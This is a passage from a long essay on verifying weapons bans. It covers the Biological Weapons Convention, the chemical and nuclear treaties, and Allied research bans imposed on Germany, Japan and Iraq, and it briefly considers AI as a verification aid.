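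Very little followed. In October the United States (2025) told a UN committee that it wanted to develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools", but did not describe them. It submitted no working paper to the December meetings and held a lunchtime event instead. The US flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed the question "What exactly is AI?" for discussion. Zanders's account of the event, *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026), reports that Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, suggested using AI to help countries complete their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not connect verification with AI when he returned to the subject at the end of his speech. When the August 2026 session opened, the only working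 paper was one from Iran, on attacks against medical and biological facilities.

AI could still help analysts compare declarations with publications, trade records and satellite images, but because violations are rare, most alarms could be false. Suppose software examined 10,000 laboratories, five of which were making weapons, and correctly flagged 90% of the guilty laboratories while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It would produce about 504 alarms, fewer than one in a hundred of them genuine. Investigators would then have to visit the laboratories or question their staff, but the treaty gives nobody the right to do so. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that the technology cannot create a verification regime that the parties have not agreed to.

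### How governments handle accusations now

The treaty has no inspectors, so governments both make accusations and judge them. After the inconclusive meeting on Ukraine in 2022, Russia became the first country to use the treaty's procedure for complaints to the Security Council, asking it to investigate American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, treats the allegations as part of a long-standing Russian disinformation campaign.

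The accusations continued in May 2026, when a Russian ambassador said Germany was running a military biological programme in Ukraine, according to *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. The think tank also says Germany failed to submit its annual declaration in 2026, and treats this as grounds for suspicion. Even if Germany did fail to submit it, dozens of other countries have done the same.

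The United States publishes its own findings every year. In the 2025 edition, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), it assesses that North Korea has "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme. In recent years it has also concluded that Russia maintains one, and has raised concerns about China and Iran. These findings are more credible than the Russian allegations, particularly given Russia's history, but they rest largely on intelligence that outsiders cannot examine. The United States has not taken the North Korean or Russian case to the Security Council, where Russia could veto any action.

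### Whether an unverifiable ban is worse than none

Critics of unverifiable bans argue that they restrain honest governments, give cover to those that cheat and make everyone else less vigilant. The Soviet programme is the obvious example, but it supports only part of this argument. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the treaty existed, so the treaty did not disarm it. The treaty may have done real harm by making Western governments slower to believe that the Soviet Union was cheating, though the Soviet Union would have hidden much of the work anyway.

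Defenders reply that the norm has held without inspectors. CBW Events observes that biological weapons have not spread as many people feared they would, and gives the treaty much of the credit. The trend gives the defenders at least some support. In 1989 the director of the CIA said that at least ten countries were working on biological weapons, whereas American reports now identify only two current offensive programmes with confidence. But the two counts use different standards, and war or a change of government ended some of the programmes. Generals may also have avoided the weapons because they still thought them of little use.

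Archives could help to separate these explanations. If they show that officials in several countries wanted biological weapons but gave them up because of the treaty, then the norm helped to restrain those countries. Evidence that governments cut their defences or ignored warnings because they trusted other parties' signatures would instead support the critics, who now lack such evidence.

The norm against biological weapons will face a harder test if the weapons become more useful to armies. Meyer opened the August session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen before in nature. If new techniques also made biological weapons more predictable, low military value could no longer explain why states forgo them. If capable states still did so, that would be much stronger evidence that the norm restrains them than the past fifty years have provided, though without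 inspectors other governments might not know whether those states were complying.

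## Chemical and nuclear treaties with and without inspection

Poison gas, unlike germ weapons, has been banned both by a treaty without inspection and by one with it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids only the use of poison gas and has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 also forbids making and keeping chemical weapons, and it has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Nuclear treaties vary just as widely, from a test ban that each side monitored with its own instruments to a system of accounts that tracks plutonium by the kilogram.

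### Gas under the Geneva Protocol

In 1920 Britain asked the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, to consider poison gas. According to Zanders, the League's military advisers replied that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question, and that limits on peacetime production would not stop armies from using gas in a war. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, then wanted chemists to publish all their research on war gases. He reasoned that armies would gain little from a weapon that their enemies understood equally well. The League agreed to study the idea, but governments kept working in secret.

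Zanders describes the protocol as a contract under which a party could use gas against an enemy that had used it first, and had no obligations to states that had not joined. *Primary Documents*, an online collection of historical texts, notes that neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the protocol before the Second World War.

Even so, armies hardly used gas on the battlefields of that war, although it had caused about a million casualties in the previous one and all the major powers had stocks. The main exception was China, where Japanese forces used it repeatedly. Italy had also used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both Italy and Ethiopia had joined the protocol. Neither the Chinese nor the Ethiopians could retaliate in kind, which is the best evidence that fear of retaliation protected everyone else. Germany had invented nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but an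 adviser wrongly told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. Scharre and Lamberth argue more generally that fear of reprisal, rather than international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war.

Fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, however. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though each knew the other could retaliate. By 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against American troops, yet the United States took Iwo Jima without using gas, though some officers had wanted to, and lost nearly 7,000 men.

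The political scientist Richard Price attributes the difference to stigma in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Governments had condemned gas shells at The Hague in 1899, before armies had used them on any scale, and condemned gas again in the 1920s. Price argues that by 1939 leaders saw gas as a separate class of weapon that needed a special justification, but made no such distinction among bombs.

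Some leaders felt this stigma only weakly. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on German cities and dismissed the moral objections as absurd. They advised against it, largely on military grounds. The German government murdered millions of people with gas in its camps, so a general revulsion against gas can't explain why its army held back.

Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) looks for the answer inside the armed forces. It compares gas with two other practices that governments had tried to restrict before the war, bombing cities and using submarines to sink merchant ships without warning. Legro judged the rule on submarines to be at least as firm as the one on gas, but it collapsed almost immediately. He argues that each service escalated in ways that suited its own idea of how to fight. Armies planned for rapid movement, which gas hinders,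 so they trained little with it and were poorly prepared when politicians asked about it.

These explanations overlap, since stigma may have helped to keep gas out of officers' training. Fear of retaliation probably mattered most on the few occasions when leaders seriously considered using gas, while Legro's account of military culture better explains why they seldom considered it. But it is hard to distinguish that culture from a professional judgement that gas was not very useful. If that judgement held armies back, the non-use of gas was partly another case of restraint over a weapon of low value.

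The Geneva Protocol failed badly in the 1980s. Iraq had been a party since 1931, but it used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops and then, in 1988, against Kurdish civilians at Halabja, killing thousands. The failure was not due to a lack of detection, since UN experts had confirmed the attacks on Iran years before Halabja. The Security Council condemned the use of gas but did not penalise Iraq, and Iran could not retaliate on a similar scale.

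### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) accepts its bans "under any circumstances", according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty Article I*, so the bans hold even if an enemy uses gas first. This ended the right to retaliate in kind. Parties must also destroy the chemical weapons and weapons plants they already have. As in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the definition of a weapon depends on purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as one if someone means to poison people with it.

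Inspectors can't easily verify what a chemical is meant for, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The closer a chemical is to a weapon, and the less civilian industry needs it, the stricter the checks.

| List | Examples | Civilian uses | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Very few | One tonne per country at most; frequent inspections |
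| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Some, such as inks | Declarations and inspections above set amounts |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale industry, including plastics | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year; some inspections |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | Very many | General declarations; occasional inspections |

A new member has 30 days to make its first declaration, as OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* explains. Inspectors then visit declared plants to check that companies have not diverted chemicals to weapons. A country may have one small facility that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, and inspectors visit it twice a year on average, according to the American Chemical Society. Other laboratories may make up to 100 grams of these chemicals a year for research or medicine without declaring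 it, an amount far too small for military use but more than enough for an assassination.

Routine visits can't uncover a plant that a government has left off its declaration. The CWC therefore allows challenge inspections, in which one member can demand a search of any site in another. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements as models for AI, reports that inspectors can set out within 12 hours and that the accused state may not refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 votes, can stop an inspection. The host may still cover equipment and restrict access to protect unrelated secrets. Inspectors may find evidence even after someone has cleaned a building, because nerve agents break down into substances that can linger in soil and paint.

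No government requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. A search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and might reveal what its intelligence services knew. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes. A request would at least have tested the procedure, though Syria might have obstructed the inspectors, as it had obstructed others.

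The inspectorate's clearest success is in verifying the destruction of weapons. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared (OPCW (2023)). The United States was the last member to finish destroying its declared weapons, sixteen years after the original deadline.

The treaty was only partly responsible for this disposal. In 1985, before the treaty existed, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing stockpile, and Russia had little military use for its leaking shells. But the treaty made the disposal visible to other governments and hard to reverse. It also covered countries such as India, which admitted to a stockpile only after joining. The four states still outside the treaty are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

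### Syria and the Novichok agents

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria then joined the CWC under Russian and American pressure, to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. The operation denied a large arsenal to every side in the civil war, but Bashar al-Assad's government kept part of its programme. The government attacked civilians with sarin again in 2017, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

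The OPCW can send investigators within a day of an alleged attack, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). In Syria, fighting and official obstruction often delayed them. Blood and soil samples could show that someone had used sarin, and impurities could link it to the stocks Syria had declared. Chlorine attacks were harder to prove, because chlorine disperses quickly and has many ordinary uses.

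Investigators initially had no authority to say who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. A joint UN–OPCW team later assigned responsibility until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017, and the next year OPCW members voted to give the task to the organisation's own staff. In 2020 the staff investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls this the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

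Inspectors could tell that Syria's declaration was wrong, but they didn't know where the missing weapons were. Syria had listed 26 locations, and the OPCW suspected about 100 more (Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)).

The answers came only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The next month Syria declared another production plant, two storage sites and an ingredient of nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In August inspectors watched 42 bombs being destroyed, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration even now. Assad's officials hid or destroyed some records,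 according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, which also reports that 18 suspects are in custody.

The Novichok case exposed a different weakness, which is that a state can leave weapons out of its declaration. Soviet chemists developed this family of nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s, while diplomats were negotiating the CWC. A Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in 1992, but the negotiators did not add the agents to the treaty's schedules of controlled chemicals, and Russia never declared them. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, a Novichok agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, and a local woman later died from the same poison.

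The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted its high purity, but did not say who had made it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence on the basis of police work and secret sources. In 2020 the OPCW found a related agent in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denied responsibility for both poisonings.

Using these agents as poisons was illegal even while they were off the schedules, because the ban depends on purpose. But factories did not have to report them, and routine inspections are designed to find militarily significant quantities. In 2019 the members added several such agents to Schedule 1, the first time they had extended the schedules. The listing makes it harder to claim a legitimate reason for having the agents, but it does little to help inspectors find a few grams. Western governments responded to the poisonings with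 expulsions and later with sanctions, some of them on Russian chemists, but none requested a challenge inspection.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. An American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal studied how to prevent others from building them and concluded that inspections alone would fail. If countries ran their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess what each government intended, and a government could switch to making bombs at short notice. The committee proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Anyone else who built such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

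Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN that June, added punishments that no great power could veto. His version also gave the authority the exclusive right to do research on atomic explosives, partly so that it would know at least as much as anyone trying to cheat. This ban on national research would have gone much further than any of the treaties on gas or germs.

The Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on whether controls should come before or after the Americans gave up their bombs. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. Moscow wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls later, which would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. In December the UN's atomic energy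 commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

A different order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin already had a large bomb project and probably would not have stopped it while the Americans knew how to build bombs and he did not. Congress might also have refused to hand over American plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments created in 1957, had far weaker powers than the plan had proposed. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, argues that governments adopted the controls they could agree on, though tighter ones were conceivable. She also points out that they had to negotiate the line between peaceful and military nuclear work.

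### Test bans

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A test in the open air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect outside the tester's borders, so none of the three needed to admit inspectors. An underground test leaves mainly a seismic signal, and the instruments of the time could not reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites, and in early 1963 they asked for seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union, which suspected espionage, offered two or three. They settled the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

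The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly benefited public health but barely slowed weapons research. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, although France and China, which had not signed, tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. The superpowers moved their tests underground, and each carried out more after 1963 than before.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not. The United States and China signed the treaty but never ratified it, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it.

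The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but the organisation preparing for it runs a network of more than 300 stations and laboratories that monitor for explosions and sample the air. The network detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, which was under a kiloton. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. In the quarter-century after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea conducted tests. The treaty probably contributed to this decline by making a test more embarrassing and harder to hide. But the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing before it opened for signature, and they could rely on data from their earlier tests. The treaty also permits computer simulations and experiments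 that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, so these countries kept their weapons laboratories open.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers countries two things in return for renouncing nuclear weapons and accepting IAEA inspections. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many members complain that the nuclear powers have not kept the disarmament promise. But these members also benefit if their neighbours remain without nuclear weapons, so they have reasons to stay in the treaty even if they think the bargain is unfair.

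The inspections, called safeguards, work like an audit. A country reports its nuclear material, and inspectors check the reports by weighing and sampling the material, sealing containers and running cameras. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. If a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, so inspectors also have to watch how material moves through the plant.

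Auditing declared material does not reveal undeclared plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them swab for traces of uranium or plutonium. Countries can decline to adopt it. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) notes that Assad's government in Syria kept nuclear material it had never reported, even after decades of safeguards.

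In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Kennedy's forecast is a poor estimate of what would have happened without the NPT, because he was describing what countries might become able to do and wanted support for a test ban. American protection of allies and the cost of building a bomb also limited the number of nuclear-armed countries. Fuhrmann and Lupu's statistical comparison is better evidence that the treaty itself had some effect.

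The NPT remains in force, but agreements among the nuclear powers have largely collapsed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

### Whether the public treats nuclear weapons as taboo

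No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald and others attribute this partly to a taboo, a stigma strong enough to rule out nuclear weapons even when they would be useful. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether the American public holds this taboo. Respondents read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was trying to build a nuclear bomb. The story compared a nuclear strike with a conventional one and predicted equal civilian deaths from both. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version.

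When the nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to succeed, only about one in five people preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance of success was 70%, about two in five did, and at 45% about half did. Most people therefore had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but it was weaker than a taboo, because many would set it aside for a better chance of success. Many of those who opposed the nuclear strike worried about the precedent it would set, which is also a judgement about consequences.

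Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked Americans about a hypothetical war in which the United States could bomb an Iranian city to avoid losing 20,000 soldiers in an invasion. Nearly three in five approved of a nuclear attack that killed 100,000 civilians, and about as many approved when the number was two million. In 2022, they and Janina Dill found that people in Britain, France and Israel were also more willing to use nuclear weapons when the weapons were more effective.

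Other studies suggest that support depends a good deal on the wording of the questions and the information people receive. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated the Iran experiment and found less support when they first asked people about the laws of war. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021) found that vivid descriptions of what a nuclear attack does to its victims also reduced support.

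These experiments show that leaders can't count on public opinion to stop a nuclear strike that looks effective. They are weaker evidence of how leaders themselves would act. Reid Pauly (2018) studied the records of American war games in which officials and officers played through crises, and found the players very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Their reasons included moral objections, fear of escalation and fear of damage to the country's reputation, so even these records cannot isolate the effect of stigma.

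### Chemical and nuclear controls compared

Nuclear weapons are easier to control through their supply chain than chemical weapons, because few companies can equip a plant that enriches uranium or separates plutonium. Most ingredients of chemical weapons have many suppliers and ordinary uses, so the CWC has to cover thousands of factories to control a much less powerful weapon. This helps explain why the IAEA audits material by the kilogram while inspectors rarely visit most chemical plants.

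Detection is harder to compare between the two fields. An enrichment plant is easier to find than a small chemical workshop, but a finished nuclear bomb is easy to hide. Chemical attacks leave evidence on victims and in soil, so inspectors who missed a weapon's production can still investigate its use. In both fields, outsiders often provided the first lead. According to Wasil and colleagues, an exiled opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then established that Iran had broken its obligations.

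Wasil and colleagues conclude that robust verification is essential, contrasting the nuclear and chemical inspectorates with the BWC, which has none. Their case histories support the narrower claim that inspections gave other governments credible evidence, but the violators' later behaviour depended more on what those governments did with it. The IAEA can only report a violation to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions on Iran. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits in exchange for sanctions relief, and inspectors confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, after which Iran gradually exceeded the limits. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026.

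An inspectorate can do little against a great power, as Russia's record shows. Russia blocked penalties on Syria in the Security Council, and the OPCW did not suspend Syria's rights until eight years after the Ghouta chemical attack. Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023. But when the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine in 2024, the OPCW called the initial evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and opened no inspection. Russia also stopped American inspections under New START in 2022. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but without inspections neither could fully check that the other did.

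Countries also benefit from joining either regime. The OPCW trains chemists and supports peaceful research, and CWC members may not sell Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty. The sales ban gave chemical companies a commercial reason to want their governments to join, and the main American industry association lobbied for ratification.

The benefits of joining a nuclear treaty are riskier to provide, because the technology members receive can bring them closer to a bomb. India, which never joined the NPT, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries then tightened their exports, which made the means to build a bomb harder to get but gave developing countries in the NPT a reason to complain that they were not getting the technology the treaty had promised.

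## Research bans imposed on defeated countries

Inspectors under the nuclear and chemical treaties see only what governments have agreed to show them, but a defeated country has less choice. After the wars that ended in 1918, 1945 and 1991, the victors banned certain weapons in Germany, Japan and Iraq and claimed the right to search for them almost anywhere. After the last two wars, they also banned research. If a ban on research can work at all, it should have worked under these conditions.

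### Germany after the First World War

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men without tanks or military aircraft, and forbade it to make or import poison gas. The treaty mostly restricted objects, and came closest to restricting research in Article 168, which closed all establishments for making, storing or designing arms except a few approved ones. Chemists could still study war gases, as long as nobody manufactured them.

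Three Allied commissions, for land, sea and air, supervised the disarmament. Under Article 208, reproduced in the State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, the military commission collected banned weapons and supervised their destruction, and Germany had to supply any documents the commission requested. According to Time's *Momentous Transition*, some 200 Allied officers toured garrisons, ships and dye factories for seven years, which cost Germany $15 million. They visited dye factories because these plants could also make gas.

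The commission destroyed tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles, but German officials hid others. In a June 1925 report, it accused them of obstruction and of secretly keeping surplus arms, according to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925). TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought* reports that officials claimed flamethrowers were for killing insects and rangefinders were for measuring the height of clouds. It also cites a 1944 study which concluded that only "a complete and prolonged military occupation" could have overcome the concealment.

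That seems to contradict the British and French officials whom Coe and Vaynman quote as saying the supervision worked. But the commission did discover many of the breaches, and the Allies then disagreed over what to do about them. In January 1925 they kept their troops in Cologne, partly because Germany had not fully disarmed. By early 1926 they had withdrawn those troops with some complaints still unresolved, because Britain in particular wanted better relations with Germany. They withdrew the military commission on 31 January 1927.

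The commission also had no right to inspect sites in the Soviet Union, where the German army did much of its forbidden work. The aircraft company Junkers opened a factory near Moscow in the early 1920s. The German army set up a flying school at Lipetsk in 1925, and later a tank school near Kazan and a poison gas testing site near the Volga. The Germans could test new designs, including tanks they called "tractors", and in return the Soviet army learned from German specialists. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed some of this cooperation. The Allies agreed to withdraw the commission the same month.

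The schools closed in 1933, after Hitler came to power and relations with Moscow soured. They had trained only a few hundred Germans and could not have equipped an army. Versailles therefore limited the number of German weapons much more than it limited the development of new ones. When Hitler openly rejected the limits in 1935, his officers could already draw on tested designs and trained instructors.

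The treaty did not mention rockets, which the German army began to study around 1930. This omission may have attracted the army to rockets, but the army was already secretly testing gas and tanks, which the treaty banned, so it had little need for a legal alternative.

### Law No. 25

In 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union occupied all of defeated Germany. Each ran its own zone, and together they made laws for all four zones through the Allied Control Council. The council's Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research* (1946), aimed to prohibit research for military purposes and to control other research that might help Germany fight a war. The four commanders signed it on 29 April 1946.

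The law distinguished applied research, including industrial development and trials of new devices, from fundamental research, meaning exploratory work to discover new knowledge. It also listed the subjects that most worried the Allies.

| Kind of research | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Applied, military or on the first list | Forbidden | Nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rockets, jet engines, shipbuilding, radar, coding machines, most war gases |
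| Applied, on the second list | Only with written permission | Ball bearings, radio valves, synthetic rubber and oil, industrial explosives |
| Other applied research | Only after notifying the authorities | Most civilian industry |
| Fundamental, on a subject from the first list | Only after notifying the authorities | Theory of the atomic nucleus |
| Fundamental, of a mainly military nature | Forbidden | None listed |

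The law also forbade harmless fundamental research if it needed installations that would be valuable for military work because of "their size or their special or peculiar construction". This rule stopped peaceful experiments, but it let inspectors look at the equipment instead of guessing what a physicist intended.

All permitted research had to take place in an authorised establishment, which the zone commander could inspect. The Control Council required a technical report from each establishment every four months, with enough data for a competent reader to check the results. The report also had to list every problem under study, its possible uses and its source of funding. Each establishment also had to produce a yearly report in language as untechnical as possible. All research staff had to register. The Control Council made the head of each establishment responsible for compliance, and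 set penalties that ranged from imprisonment to hard labour for life or, in serious cases, death.

The lists were detailed. The Control Council forbade applied research on hydrogen peroxide, a rocket fuel, at concentrations above 50%, and on highly toxic products of bacteria and plants unless they had therapeutic uses. Seven months later its amendment, *Änderung des Gesetzes Nr. 25* (1946), lowered the hydrogen peroxide limit to 37%.

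### How the controls worked and why they ended

The CIA's *Research Establishments* describes a complete set of applications and reports that German institutes in the American zone filed for 1946 to 1948. It is less clear how well officials read them. In *Science as Reparations* (Edelstein 1948), a former adviser to the American secretary of state complained that the officials who approved projects in the zone understood little science. He added that separate bureaucracies supervised universities and industry.

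British officials doubted the policy from the start, according to the historian Charlie Hall's *Pushed into Pragmatism* (2017). A cabinet paper of September 1945 set industrial disarmament the modest aim of lengthening the time Germany would need to rearm, so that the Allies could step in with few resources. That same month, military planners warned that purely restrictive controls on science would cause "unrest and rancour" among scientists. Law No. 25 also threatened Germany's economic recovery, and Britain was paying heavily to support its occupation zone.

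The Cold War turned these doubts into a change of policy. A ban on rocket research in Germany did not stop German engineers from building rockets elsewhere. The four powers that had signed Law No. 25 were all recruiting German specialists, and employed them on some of the subjects it prohibited in Germany. In May 1946 British intelligence feared that combining German brains with Russian resources might prove the most important result of the occupation. Physics Today reported in 1951 that the chemist Peter Thiessen and many colleagues had gone to institutes near the Black Sea to work on the Soviet atomic project.

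Other scientists stayed in Germany. Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, whom Britain had interned in 1945, returned to run leading research institutes. Hall describes less fortunate colleagues who received no foreign offer, could not work in their own fields, and resented those who had left.

The Allies loosened the controls in stages. When West Germany gained its own government in 1949, they reserved their powers over disarmament and "related fields of scientific research", according to the Occupation Statute in the Federal Register (1949). In May 1951 they relaxed the nuclear rules and allowed licensed researchers to separate small amounts of uranium isotopes, though most applied nuclear physics remained forbidden. In a letter that July, now in the files of the CIA (1951), the American embassy in London passed on a professor's concern about how anyone would control German science after a peace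 treaty, since the new constitution guaranteed freedom of research.

The occupation of West Germany ended in May 1955, and the remaining research controls ended with it. West Germany joined NATO and promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. Its allies now wanted its industry and soldiers to help resist the Soviet Union.

No secret German weapons programme from the occupation years has come to light, so Law No. 25 probably did what the Allies wanted inside Germany. But the country was poor, bombed and divided, and many of its best scientists had left before or after the war. It would have built few advanced weapons then even without the law.

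### Japan's cyclotrons

Japan had run two small atomic bomb projects during the war, and neither came close to making a weapon. In September 1945 the American occupation authorities forbade work on separating uranium isotopes. In November, American soldiers took apart the country's five cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for experiments. Two belonged to the physicist Yoshio Nishina's laboratory in Tokyo, two were in Osaka and one was in Kyoto. The soldiers sank Nishina's machines in Tokyo Bay.

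Nishina had wanted to use his cyclotrons for biology and medicine, and the occupation authorities had at first given him permission. The machines could not have produced enough material for a bomb. American scientists protested their destruction, which some compared to burning books. The secretary of war, Robert Patterson, admitted it was a mistake. His department had sent the order to destroy them in his name without showing it to him.

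In January 1947 the Far Eastern Commission, which represented the countries that had fought Japan, called for a ban on all atomic energy research, fundamental as well as applied. This ban was broader than the German law, which allowed fundamental nuclear research under supervision. However, theoretical physicists needed little equipment, and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga continued the work on quantum theory that later won him a Nobel Prize. Aeronautical research was also forbidden, and some aircraft engineers moved to the railways, where they helped design the first bullet trains.

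The ban on nuclear research in Japan ended with the occupation in April 1952, because the peace treaty contained no such restriction. The Cold War had turned Japan, like Germany, from an enemy into a useful ally. Enforcement had already softened, and Nishina's institute had begun to build a new cyclotron with American encouragement. In 1954 the Japanese parliament approved its first funding for nuclear power.

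Japan has never built nuclear weapons, but a research ban that lasted less than seven years can't explain that. The country later acquired reactors and a large stock of plutonium. American protection and memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are more plausible reasons.

### Inspections in Iraq

Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, but the victors did not occupy it. In Resolution 687, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons work, along with the related research facilities. Sanctions would continue until it complied. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, inspected the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA inspected the nuclear one.

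Iraq resisted almost immediately. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries carrying uranium-enrichment equipment. In September they held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days, after it found documents on the bomb project. The inspectors still dismantled the nuclear programme. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agents and more than 38,000 chemical munitions, most of them after the fighting had ended and without an occupying army.

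UNSCOM's inspectors took longer to find the biological programme. Iraq at first denied having one, then admitted only to some research. The inspectors learned from trade records that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. This was nearly two centuries' supply for its hospitals, which used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995 it admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin, but still denied putting them in weapons.

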